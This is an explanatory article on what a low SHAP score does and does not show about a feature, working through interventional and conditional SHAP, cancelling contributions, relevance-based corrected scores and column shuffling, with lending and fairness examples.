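# Can a low SHAP score show that a feature is unimportant, and are low-bias features also predictive?

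## What does SHAP measure, and what could "unimportant" mean?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining how a machine-learning model uses its inputs, called features. It divides each prediction among the features and gives each one a score. It is often used on tabular data, where each row is a person or case and each column is a feature such as income, age or blood pressure. For example, a lender might run SHAP on a model that scores loan applications, find that postcode has a score close to zero, and want to write in the model's documentation that the model does not use postcode.

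Whether the lender is justified in writing this depends partly on how SHAP calculates the score and partly on what "use" means. The lender may mean that deleting postcode from the program would change no decisions. A data scientist may take the same sentence to mean that postcode is worthless for predicting repayment, and a regulator may take it as an assurance that applicants from a mostly minority district get the same treatment as everyone else. A SHAP score is much more relevant to some of these readings than to others.

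### Shapley's formula on two features

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into SHAP: the features are the players, and the payoff is the model's prediction for one case. Let $N$ be the set of all features. For any subset $S$ of them, a "coalition", let $v(S)$ be the prediction one would expect from knowing only the features in $S$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

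$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ joins the coalition, and the fraction is its weight. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an equivalent description that is easier to picture. Suppose the features are revealed one at a time in a random order. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The SHAP values of all the features add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

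Suppose the lender's model has only two features. It starts each score at 300, then adds 4 points for every thousand of yearly income and 10 points for every year in the current job. The average applicant earns 50 thousand and has 6 years in the job, so the average score is 560. One applicant earns 40 thousand, has 9 years in the job, and scores 550.

With nothing known about this applicant, the expected score is 560. With only income known, it is 300 + 160 + 60 = 520, and with only the years known, it is 300 + 200 + 90 = 590. Adding income first lowers the expected score from 560 to 520, and adding the years then raises it to 550. Adding the years first raises it from 560 to 590, and adding income then lowers it to 550. Income contributes −40 and the years contribute +30 in both orders, so these are their SHAP values. They sum to −10, the change from 560 to 550.

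The order made no difference because the model is additive, meaning it has no term in which income and years interact. Lundberg and Lee derive a shortcut for linear models, assuming the features are independent. The SHAP value is the feature's weight times its difference from the mean, here 4 × (40 − 50) = −40. When features do interact, a feature's contribution can change with the order, and the formula gives only the average.

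### Two ways to fill in what is missing

Most models cannot run with a blank in one column, so SHAP has to choose a value to put there. To find the expected score from income alone, the calculation above used 6 years as the time in the job, which is the average over all applicants. But people who earn 40 thousand may typically have spent less time in their jobs.

Interventional SHAP fills in the missing features from their overall distribution and ignores their correlation with the known ones. Conditional SHAP, which some authors call observational, fills them in from their distribution among cases that share the known values. Writing $f$ for the model, $x$ for the case to be explained, $X$ for a random case and $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$, the two versions are

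$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose that applicants who earn 40 thousand have been in the job for 4 years on average, and that applicants with 9 years in the job earn 60 thousand on average. Under the conditional version, the expected score given income alone falls to 500, and the expected score given years in the job alone rises to 630. Income's SHAP value is now −70, the average of −60 and −80, and the value for years in the job is +60, the average of +70 and +50. The sum is still −10. The model, the applicant and the decision haven't changed, but one SHAP value has doubled and the other has nearly doubled.

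The difference between the versions matters most for a feature the model doesn't use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example with two yes/no features that always have the same value and a model that outputs the first without using the second. When both features equal 1, interventional SHAP gives the first feature 1/2 and the unused one 0. Conditional SHAP gives each of them 1/4, because knowing the unused feature's value is enough to know the other's.

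The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with the features the model uses. Similarly, when Sundararajan and Najmi tested a diabetes model that used three of ten features, conditional SHAP gave non-zero values to the other seven. They add that conditional values estimated directly from training data are very sensitive to noise, so some of that credit may be an artefact of having only 442 patients.

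Researchers disagree about which version is right. Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional one. They argue that asking why a program gave a certain output means asking what happens when its inputs change, and that a program's inputs cause its output regardless of how income, age and health affect one another in the real world. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies a drawback of each version. Conditional SHAP needs an additional model of how the features are related, while interventional SHAP runs the original model on combinations of values that may never occur.

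Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values should depend on the purpose. On data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, they trained a model of default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and reset up to ten features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This test favors interventional values, since in a linear model they are exactly the change that resetting a feature produces, but it does show that they are more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change. Conditional values were more useful for a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the conditional ranking for a sparse linear model recovered more of the 40.

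In practice, most SHAP scores are interventional, whether or not their users know it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version but approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the interventional version. The two versions agree when the features are independent but generally differ otherwise. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore ask authors to report which version they used along with the scores. The lender's near-zero score for postcode is incomplete without that information.

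### From one decision to a whole model

Everything so far concerns a single applicant. The score that the lender saw for postcode is more likely to be an aggregate SHAP value, the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature over many data points:

$$\bar\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|.$$

The score averages absolute SHAP values because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. In the two-feature loan model, the SHAP value of income is 4 times the difference between an applicant's income and the average income. These values sum to zero over all applicants, and a plain average would be zero for every feature.

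Aggregate SHAP is in the units of the model's output and depends on both the model and the population. If incomes are on average 12 thousand away from the mean, income gets an aggregate of 48 points. If every applicant's income were within one thousand of the mean, income would get at most 4 points, even though its weight in the model was the same. The theory also includes no threshold below which a score counts as near zero.

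Practitioners separate important features from unimportant ones by eye or by rule of thumb. Basu (2025), in *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, a tutorial for Python programmers, treats features whose values cluster tightly around zero as having relatively minor influence. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, describe the stronger practice of discarding the features at the bottom of the ranking. But most of the ten scientific papers they list look at the top of the ranking instead, and their rules differ: one keeps the best 20 of 48 variables, another the best 4 of 32, and a third counts a feature as significant if its score is at least twice the average. Deleting low-scoring features seems to be rarer than treating them as if they did nothing.

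That habit appears to have a theorem behind it. Among the properties that single out Shapley's formula is the dummy property, which Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, state as follows: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without feature $i$, then $\phi_i=0$. A feature that changes no coalition's value gets zero. Under interventional SHAP, a feature that the model never reads changes no coalition's value, so it is certain to score zero. (Under conditional SHAP it can change some, as body mass index did, and the property then promises nothing about it.)

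Under the dummy property, a feature the model doesn't use gets a SHAP score of zero. The lender wants to infer the converse, that a feature with a score of zero is unused, but the converse is false.

### Five claims in one word

Misreadings of this kind are common with explanation methods. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a loan applicant whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years and assumes the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but the explanation doesn't guarantee that. They want the provider of an explanation to state what follows from it. For a low SHAP score, the provider would have to say which of at least five kinds of unimportance is meant. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, formally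 define most of them and give examples where a feature is unimportant in one sense but not in another.

In the strictest sense, a feature is unimportant if the function never varies with it. If postcode is unimportant in this sense, changing it never changes the score, whatever the other inputs are, including combinations that no applicant has. A programmer could then delete postcode from the code.

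A weaker claim, and often the one that matters to a lender, is that the model does not rely on the feature for inputs that occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make this precise by requiring that any two possible inputs that agree on all the other features get the same output, so that one could compute the output without the feature. Suppose a lender's file holds income twice, in two identical columns, and the model averages them. The function varies with each column, since entering 0 and 0 gives 0 while entering 2 and 0 gives 1. But the two columns always match for real applicants, so either one is enough to compute the output. "Inputs that occur" has to mean all the inputs the population could produce, not just those in the file. In a file of a few thousand people, perhaps no two share the same income, age and balance to the cent, and the condition would then hold trivially for postcode,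 however the model used it.

Someone who wants to simplify the system may instead call a feature unimportant if a retrained model would do as well without it. Raskutti and colleagues compare the lowest error that a class of models can reach with and without the feature. This comparison covers all the models the lender might have trained, so it may not describe the one in use. That model may depend heavily on postcode even though a new one would be just as accurate using income and employment, or it may ignore a feature that would improve a better model. The result also depends on the class of models. For example, suppose $X_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and both $X_2$ and the outcome equal $X_1^2$. Removing $X_2$ raises the lowest error for linear models, but not for models flexible enough to compute $X_1^2$ from $X_1$.

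"Unimportant" could also mean that the feature carries no information about the outcome, a claim about the world that would make sense even if nobody had trained a model. A feature can be uninformative alone or uninformative once the others are known. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R software package for feature importance, treats this as a central distinction between methods and warns that importance for prediction is not equivalent to statistical dependence in general. Suppose a borrower defaults exactly when two yes/no features differ, and each feature is an independent fair coin toss. Either feature alone does not help predict default, but the two together determine it. Retraining without a feature can also miss information that the feature carries. For example, a feature that affects only how widely outcomes scatter around their average is informative, but dropping it does not increase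 squared error.

A high SHAP score does not show that a feature is informative, either. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) reports on models that predict whether fragments of tumour protein will provoke an immune response. One of the features, the name of the gene, has 173 different values across only 199 fragments. The paper warns that such a feature can have a high aggregate SHAP value while carrying no information, since the model sees too few examples of each gene to learn anything reliable. This is possible because the SHAP formula uses the model's outputs and the distribution of the inputs, but not the true outcomes. A SHAP score is therefore evidence about what a particular model does, and using it to support the claims about retraining or information requires further assumptions.

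In the fifth sense, the regulator's, a feature is unimportant if the protected attribute behind it does not affect decisions. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not, or may not, depend. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as postcode often does about ethnicity. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that removing the protected attribute from the data does not ensure equal treatment, because proxies still carry information about it. Postcode might have no influence on the model's output while ethnicity still affects it through surname or type of employment. The regulator's claim is therefore about the whole set of features, and a SHAP score for one feature covers only part of it.

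### Two gaps between groups

Fairness researchers usually begin with a model's decisions. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. The equalized odds gap is the difference between groups in true positive and false positive rates. In lending, these rates are the shares of good borrowers and of bad borrowers whom the model approves. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, a parity gap of zero means that the prediction is independent of the protected attribute, and an equalized odds gap of zero means that it is independent once the true outcome is known.

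The following invented counts are for 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 28 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 12 |
| Would default, refused | 32 | 48 |

The model approves 56 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, so the demographic parity gap is 16 percentage points. Of those who would repay, it approves 48 of 60 in group A, or 80 percent, and 28 of 40 in group B, or 70 percent. Of those who would default, it approves 8 of 40 in group A and 12 of 60 in group B, or 20 percent in both. The equalized odds gap is 10 points for true positives and 0 for false positives. Anyone who needs a single number can report the larger gap.

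Closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. If the model approved 32 of the 40 good borrowers in group B, the equalized odds gap would vanish, but group B would still have 44 approvals to the other group's 56. The remaining 12-point gap comes from the different shares of good borrowers in the two groups, and the arithmetic alone does not determine whether it counts as bias. A feature can therefore add a lot to one gap and nothing to the other, so calling it "low-bias" means little without naming the measure.

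A lender can compute either gap without looking inside the model, but it needs to know each applicant's group, which many lenders do not record. The equalized odds gap also requires the true outcome, which a lender never observes for applicants it refused.

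## Does a zero for one decision show that the feature played no part in it?

In the lender's two-feature model, an applicant who earns exactly the average of 50 thousand gets a SHAP value of zero for income. The model still added 200 points for her income, and her score would have been 40 points lower if she had earned 40 thousand. The zero means only that her income did not move her score away from the average.

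A reader who knows this convention can allow for it by checking whether the applicant's value is typical. Zeros caused by interactions between features are harder to spot. A feature can raise the expected score if SHAP reveals it early and lower it if SHAP reveals it late, and these effects can average to zero.

### Contributions that cancel

Kumar and colleagues give a deliberately contrived example. A university scores applicants by gender and department alone, using

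$$f(g,d)=g+d-2gd,$$

where $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and $d$ is 1 for one department (call it A) and −1 for the other (B). It admits an applicant if the score is above 0. Suppose that $g$ and $d$ are independent and that each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The average score is then 0, and interventional and conditional SHAP agree.

A woman applies to department A. Her score is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the university rejects her. The SHAP value of her gender is the average of its contributions when it is revealed before and after her department. Women score 0 in department A and 2 in department B, so revealing her gender first raises the expected score from 0 to 1, a contribution of +1. In department A, women score 0 and men score 2, so if her department is revealed first, the expected score is 1, and revealing her gender then lowers it to 0, a contribution of −1. The average is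 0, and the same arithmetic gives 0 for department.

A man who applied to the same department would score −1 + 1 + 2 = 2 and get in, yet someone who read her two SHAP values would conclude that neither her gender nor her choice of department had anything to do with her rejection. The table gives the calculation for all four kinds of applicant.

| Applicant | Score | Decision | Contribution of gender if revealed first | Contribution of gender if revealed second | SHAP value of gender |
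|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, department A | 0 | rejected | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Woman, department B | 2 | admitted | +1 | +3 | 2 |
| Man, department A | 2 | admitted | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Man, department B | −4 | rejected | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Changing gender alone would reverse the decision in every row, yet gender scores zero in two of them. If the university sent each rejected applicant her own SHAP values as an explanation, the woman in the first row could wrongly conclude that gender played no part in her rejection. An analyst who looked at the whole model would see that gender matters, because its aggregate SHAP value is (0 + 2 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1, the same as that of department. For some other models, however, even the aggregate is zero for a feature that the model uses.

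The zero also depends on which output SHAP explains. If the university ran SHAP on the decision, coded as 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, her gender would get −1/4. Revealing it first would leave the expected admission rate at one half, and revealing it second would lower the rate from one half to zero, so the two effects would not cancel.

### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose the Shapley residual as a warning sign for such cases. It compares a feature's contributions across all the coalitions it can join. If the feature adds the same amount to every coalition, its SHAP value equals that amount and averaging loses no information. If the amounts differ, the feature interacts with others, and the residual measures how much information the average leaves out.

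To calculate it, one lists every step in which some feature joins a coalition. Steps in which feature $i$ joins get its contribution, and all other steps get 0. Kumar and colleagues write this list as $\nabla_i v$. They then look for an assignment of values to coalitions, $v_i$, whose own changes $\nabla v_i$ along the same steps come as close as possible to the list, by least squares. The residual is the remainder:

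$$r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i.$$

The SHAP value is the difference in $v_i$ between the full coalition and the empty one. For the rejected woman, the list for gender has +1 and −1 for the steps where gender joins, and 0 for both steps where department joins. The closest fit is ½, −½, ½ and −½, which leaves a residual of ½, −½, −½ and ½. The fit gives a SHAP value of 0, but the residual has length 1.

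The residual of gender also has length 1 for the other three kinds of applicant, including those for whom its SHAP value is 2 or −2. A large residual therefore shows that a feature's effect depends on other features, but one still has to look at the contributions to find out whether they cancelled. A residual of zero doesn't prove that a feature is harmless either. For the applicant with exactly average income, income has a SHAP value of zero, and its residual is also zero because the loan model has no interactions. Her score would still change if her income did.

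The same cancellation occurs with real data. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree on three quarters of 20,560 records from an office to predict from the light level and the hour whether the room was occupied. On the remaining records, the tree separated occupied from empty rooms almost perfectly. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, the expected probability of occupancy was 0.24 with neither feature known, 0.40 with only the light level known, 0.25 with only the hour known, and 0.01 with both known. Light contributed +0.16 when revealed first and −0.24 when revealed second, so its SHAP value, the average of the two, was only −0.04, even though learning the light level after the hour lowered the probability from 0.25 to 0.01.

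Computing residuals requires the value of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features. They also say that researchers have yet to test whether seeing residuals helps people make better decisions, and that residuals may be as hard to interpret as SHAP values.

### Features that suffice for a decision

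In the admissions example, explaining the decision instead of the score removed the zero, but this does not always work. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) searched small models whose inputs and output are all yes or no. They found cases where a feature's exact SHAP value was zero even though the feature was, in their terms, relevant to the prediction.

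Their definition of relevance comes from logic. For a given case, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values keeps the model's prediction the same whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. You can read each minimal set as a rule, such as "if the income is high and the debt is low, approve".

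A three-feature example comes from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. In lending terms, it might work as follows. The lender judges new customers by their credit report and existing customers by their account record, and approves anyone whose relevant document is good. An existing customer with a good report and a good record applies and is approved. Assume, as Huang and Marques-Silva do, that the features are independent and that each is equally likely to be yes or no. The contributions of customer status are then:

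| Already known | Expected approval before status | Expected approval after status | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Good report | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| Good record | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
| Good report and good record | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

If only the good report is known, learning that the applicant is an existing customer lowers the chance of approval, because the lender will not look at the report. If only the good record is known, it raises the chance by the same amount. The SHAP value of status is therefore 0, while the report gets 1/8 and the record 3/8. But status is relevant, because it belongs to one of the two minimal sufficient sets, {report, record} and {record, status}.

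This zero is easier to defend than the one in the admissions example. Both documents were good, so changing the applicant's status alone would not have changed the decision. Being a new customer would have led to a rejection only if the report had been bad. But status did determine which document the lender looked at, so it is still wrong to say that status played no part in how the program reached its decision.

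SHAP can also give an irrelevant feature a score larger in magnitude than those of the relevant features. In another of their examples, a model with four yes/no features outputs 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. When all four features are 1, the output is 0. The values of the first three features guarantee that output and form the only minimal sufficient set, so the fourth is irrelevant. Its SHAP value is 0.17, while each of the others has a value of −0.12.

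Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a relevant feature can score zero in models with any odd number of features, starting at three. Their construction takes any yes/no function, copies it onto a second set of features, and adds a switch that selects one of the copies, as customer status does above. With five features, it guarantees that this happens in at least 14 of about 4.3 billion possible functions. They describe their bounds as loose, so the true number may be far higher. In their earlier search, they found such cases to be fairly common. Neither the bounds nor the search shows how often the problem arises in models that people train on real data, where features are neither independent nor evenly spread.

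### The same problem with numerical outputs

A feature that determines the output can also get a SHAP value of 0 in a model that outputs numbers, so the problem does not depend on treating yes and no as 1 and 0. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives such a model, a regression tree with two yes/no features. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. When both features are 1, the first alone determines the output. Its contributions are +1/4 and −1/4, so its SHAP value is 0, while the second feature gets 1/4.

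The second feature's SHAP score comes entirely from the branch of the tree that this case doesn't take. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, show this by replacing the two outputs on that branch with $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$. For any $\alpha$, the first feature scores 0 and the second scores $\alpha$. With $\alpha=100$, the second feature would score 100 even though changing it makes no difference in this case.

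*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to Lipschitz-continuous models, in which a small change in the inputs can cause only a proportionately small change in the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe such a model with two numerical features in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, an overview of this work. The feature that determines the output gets a SHAP score of 0, and the other gets 1/2. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP.

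### Are relevance and contribution the same question?

One reply to this critique is that SHAP was never meant to measure relevance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes attribution methods as scoring how much each feature contributes to a prediction, rather than looking for a subset of features that is enough to preserve or change it. A feature that belongs to a sufficient set can still have an average contribution of zero, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

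The reply also explains the four-feature example. The output can be 1 only if the fourth feature is 1, so a 1 there brings a case closer to that output than the average case is. This is what a positive contribution means, even if the other features rule out an output of 1.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledged in their first paper that some explanation methods aim to rank features by importance rather than select the relevant ones. But they point out that the researchers who introduced Shapley values for explaining predictions presented them as measures of influence, under which a feature without influence gets zero. One could also object that other versions of Shapley values exist. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that the critique targets a well-established definition and that the counterexamples are numerous. In 2025, Létoffé and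 colleagues argued that a version using a fixed baseline for missing features also has critical limitations.

Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading unless they are zero for all the irrelevant features and no others. By that definition, any measure of average contribution will sometimes mislead. A proof that SHAP does so shows that average contribution differs from relevance, not that SHAP miscalculates contributions. But the critics are right that a zero doesn't show that a feature played no part in a decision. People do read a zero that way, and the examples show that the inference is invalid even when SHAP values are exact and the features are independent.

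### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues do not want to abandon Shapley's formula. They blame the value that SHAP assigns to each coalition, the expected prediction, and replace it with

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the features in } S \text{ suffice for the prediction,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rest of the formula stays the same. A feature's corrected score is the share of all orders in which revealing it makes an insufficient set sufficient. For the approved customer, the account record does this in four of the six orders, and the credit report and the customer status do it in one each. The table compares SHAP values and corrected scores in the worked examples. For the admissions case, both are calculated for the applicant's numerical score, although the corrected scores would be the same for the decision.

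| Case | Feature | SHAP value | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected woman, department A | Gender | 0 | 1/2 |
| | Department | 0 | 1/2 |
| Approved existing customer | Credit report | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| | Account record | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| | Customer status | 0 | 1/6 |
| Regression tree | First feature | 0 | 1 |
| | Second feature | 1/4 | 0 |

A feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. Fixing one more feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so every contribution is 0 or 1, and no negative contributions can cancel the positive ones.

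The corrected scores have no negative contributions, so they can't show whether a feature counted for or against someone. Gender gets 1/2 for all four kinds of university applicant, whether it helped or hurt them. The scores also don't measure the size of an effect, and they add up to 1 rather than to the difference between the prediction and the average. A lender could not use them to tell an applicant how many points she had lost because of her income.

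With numerical outputs, the analyst also has to choose how large a difference counts as a change. In the regression tree, the first feature is the only relevant one at any threshold below 1/2. If differences of up to 1/2 counted as no change, fixing the second feature at 1 would also be sufficient, because the output could then only be 1 or 3/2. Both features would then be relevant, each with a corrected score of 1/2.

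Corrected scores are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case, even for some families of models whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed efficiently. They suggest a repair that needs less computation. It keeps the SHAP software but replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the prediction being explained and 0 if it doesn't. On six small decision trees from the critics' own earlier collection of problematic examples, the ordinary software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. The repair doesn't help with the approved customer, where status still gets a zero because that model's output is already 1 or 0.

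For larger models, Marques-Silva and colleagues built nuSHAP, which estimates corrected scores from random orderings of the features. It checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so its results hold for the sample but may not hold for the model. If nobody else in the sample shares an applicant's age and postcode, those two features will look sufficient because the sample contains no counterexample.

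They compared nuSHAP with the ordinary software on 11 datasets, using a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few places. With features ranked by absolute SHAP value, the average agreement was 0.84 on a dataset with 4 features, 0.31 on one with 14, and 0.08 on one with 85. Marques-Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that SHAP misleads in practice, which assumes that nuSHAP's ranking is the right one. The experiment does show that the choice of definition can greatly change the ranking on ordinary tabular data. Speed need not decide that choice, since nuSHAP took 1.9 seconds per case on the 14-feature data and SHAP took 3.4.

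nuSHAP always gives an irrelevant feature an estimate of exactly zero, but Marques-Silva and colleagues note that it can also give a relevant feature zero. This can happen when the feature makes a difference in so few orders that nuSHAP never samples any of them.

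## Does a near-zero average show that the model ignores the feature?

A zero score for one applicant is weak evidence about the whole model. But the lender has an aggregate score for postcode, which is zero only if postcode scores zero for every applicant. In the admissions example, gender scored zero for some applicants but not all, so its aggregate score was above zero.

This safeguard works as long as every combination of feature values can occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that when some combinations never occur, a feature the model relies on can have an interventional SHAP value of zero for every case in the data.

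### Zero for every case

Their main example has two numerical features that always lie on a ring when plotted against each other. The model's output on the ring depends on both features, yet the SHAP value of the first is zero at every point. They found this function by computer optimization, along with some smaller ones. One of these is defined on a grid of nine cells, only four of which contain data.

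An invented example of that size is small enough to check by hand. Each feature can be 0, 1 or 2. Only four of the nine possible combinations occur, all equally often, but the table gives the model's output for all nine.

| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 | Feature 2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 0 | −3 (never occurs) | 1 | −3 (never occurs) |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 (never occurs) | 0 |
| Feature 1 = 2 | 3 (never occurs) | −1 | 3 (never occurs) |

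In the four real cases, feature 1 alone determines the output, which is 1, 0 or −1 when feature 1 is 0, 1 or 2, respectively. Feature 2 alone does not, since it equals 1 in two cases with opposite outputs. So the model relies on feature 1 but not feature 2.

SHAP gives the reverse. In the case (0, 1), feature 1 is 0, feature 2 is 1 and the output is 1. With neither feature known, the expected output is 0, the average over the four cases. If only feature 1 is known, interventional SHAP fills in feature 2 from the whole dataset. Half the time it draws a 1, giving an output of 1, and half the time it draws a 0 or a 2, giving −3, so the expected output is −1. If only feature 2 is known, the possible outputs are 1, 0 and −1, which average 0. Feature 1 therefore contributes −1 when revealed first and +1 when revealed second, so its SHAP value, the average of the two, is 0.

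| Case | Output | Expected output, only feature 1 known | Expected output, only feature 2 known | SHAP value of feature 1 | SHAP value of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The aggregate score is 0 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2. An analyst who dropped the lower-scoring feature would remove the only one the model needs.

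The contributions cancel because of the model's outputs at the four corners of the grid, where there are no real cases. Suppose a second model gives the same outputs for the real cases, but gives 1 at both corners where feature 1 is 0 and −1 at both corners where it is 2. This model ignores feature 2, and SHAP attributes its output entirely to feature 1. The two models have opposite SHAP scores even though they would treat every real applicant identically.

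Training does little to determine which of the two a lender gets, because a training algorithm compares the model's outputs only with the cases it has. The outputs elsewhere depend on how that type of model extrapolates. An exact zero at every point would still be quite a coincidence, and examples found by optimization show that it can happen but not how often. Partial cancellation is more likely. If the corner values were −2 and 2 instead of −3 and 3, feature 1 would get an aggregate of 0.125 and feature 2 would get 0.375, which is still the wrong order. Someone could also deliberately build a model so that a feature it relies on gets a low score.

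Conditional SHAP uses only feature combinations that occur in the data, and in this example it ranks the features correctly, with aggregates of 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. But the estimates it depends on can be poor. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outputs ten times its second feature and never uses the first. The features are independent, and the analyst has 100 cases. One is an outlier with a first feature of 5 and a second feature of 1, so its prediction is 10. No other case has a first feature of 5, so the estimated expected output given that value is also 10, and the unused feature gets about half the credit. Smoothing the data or assuming a simple distribution reduces this kind of error, but Zhao and colleagues show that it introduces another kind if the assumption is wrong.

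### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep interventional SHAP but change the data it runs on. The analyst shuffles each column of the table of cases independently, so every column keeps its own values but the rows now combine values from different people. The analyst then computes SHAP values for the shuffled rows, also using shuffled rows to fill in missing features, and averages the absolute SHAP values as usual. The model needs no retraining, and the SHAP software needs no changes. In the SHAP package's KernelExplainer class, for instance, the shuffled table would serve as both the background data and the cases to explain.

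In a large shuffled table made from the four-point example, each feature is 1 in half the rows, 0 in a quarter and 2 in a quarter. Each corner accounts for one row in 16. Feature 1 has a score of −2 at the two corners where its value is 0, a score of 2 at the other two corners, and a score of 0 everywhere else, so its aggregate is 4/16 × 2 = 0.5. Feature 2 has a score of 1 or −1 at the corners and at the two real cases with non-zero outputs, so its aggregate is also 0.5.

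Shuffling has revealed that the model uses feature 1, but feature 2's score hasn't changed, even though the model could do without feature 2 on real data. The score after shuffling reflects what the model does on all combinations of feature values, including those that never occur, so a high score doesn't show that the model relies on a feature for real cases.

Shuffling only recombines values already in the sample. Suppose the model uses postcode only for non-resident applicants, who make up one in 5,000 applicants. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has about an 82 percent chance of containing no non-residents, and postcode's score in that sample would then be exactly zero, whether or not the values were shuffled.

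### Why zero is enough after shuffling

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the set of all combinations the extended support. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if changing the feature never changes the model's output there.

The proof is short for two features. Write $c$ for the average output, $g(x_1)$ for the expected output when only feature 1 is known, and $h(x_2)$ for the expected output when only feature 2 is known. The SHAP value of feature 1 is

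$$\phi_1(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12\bigl[g(x_1)-c+f(x_1,x_2)-h(x_2)\bigr].$$

If it is zero for every combination, then

$$f(x_1,x_2)=c+h(x_2)-g(x_1).$$

Hold $x_1$ fixed and average both sides over the values of feature 2, in proportion to how often they occur. The left side becomes $g(x_1)$ by definition, and the right side becomes a constant minus $g(x_1)$. So $2g(x_1)$ is constant, which means $g$ doesn't vary with feature 1, and by the second equation neither does $f$.

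The averaging step works only if the second equation holds for every pairing of $x_1$ with a value of feature 2. In the four-point example, it holds for the real cases but fails at the corners. At the corner where both features are 0, the right side is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, but the model outputs −3.

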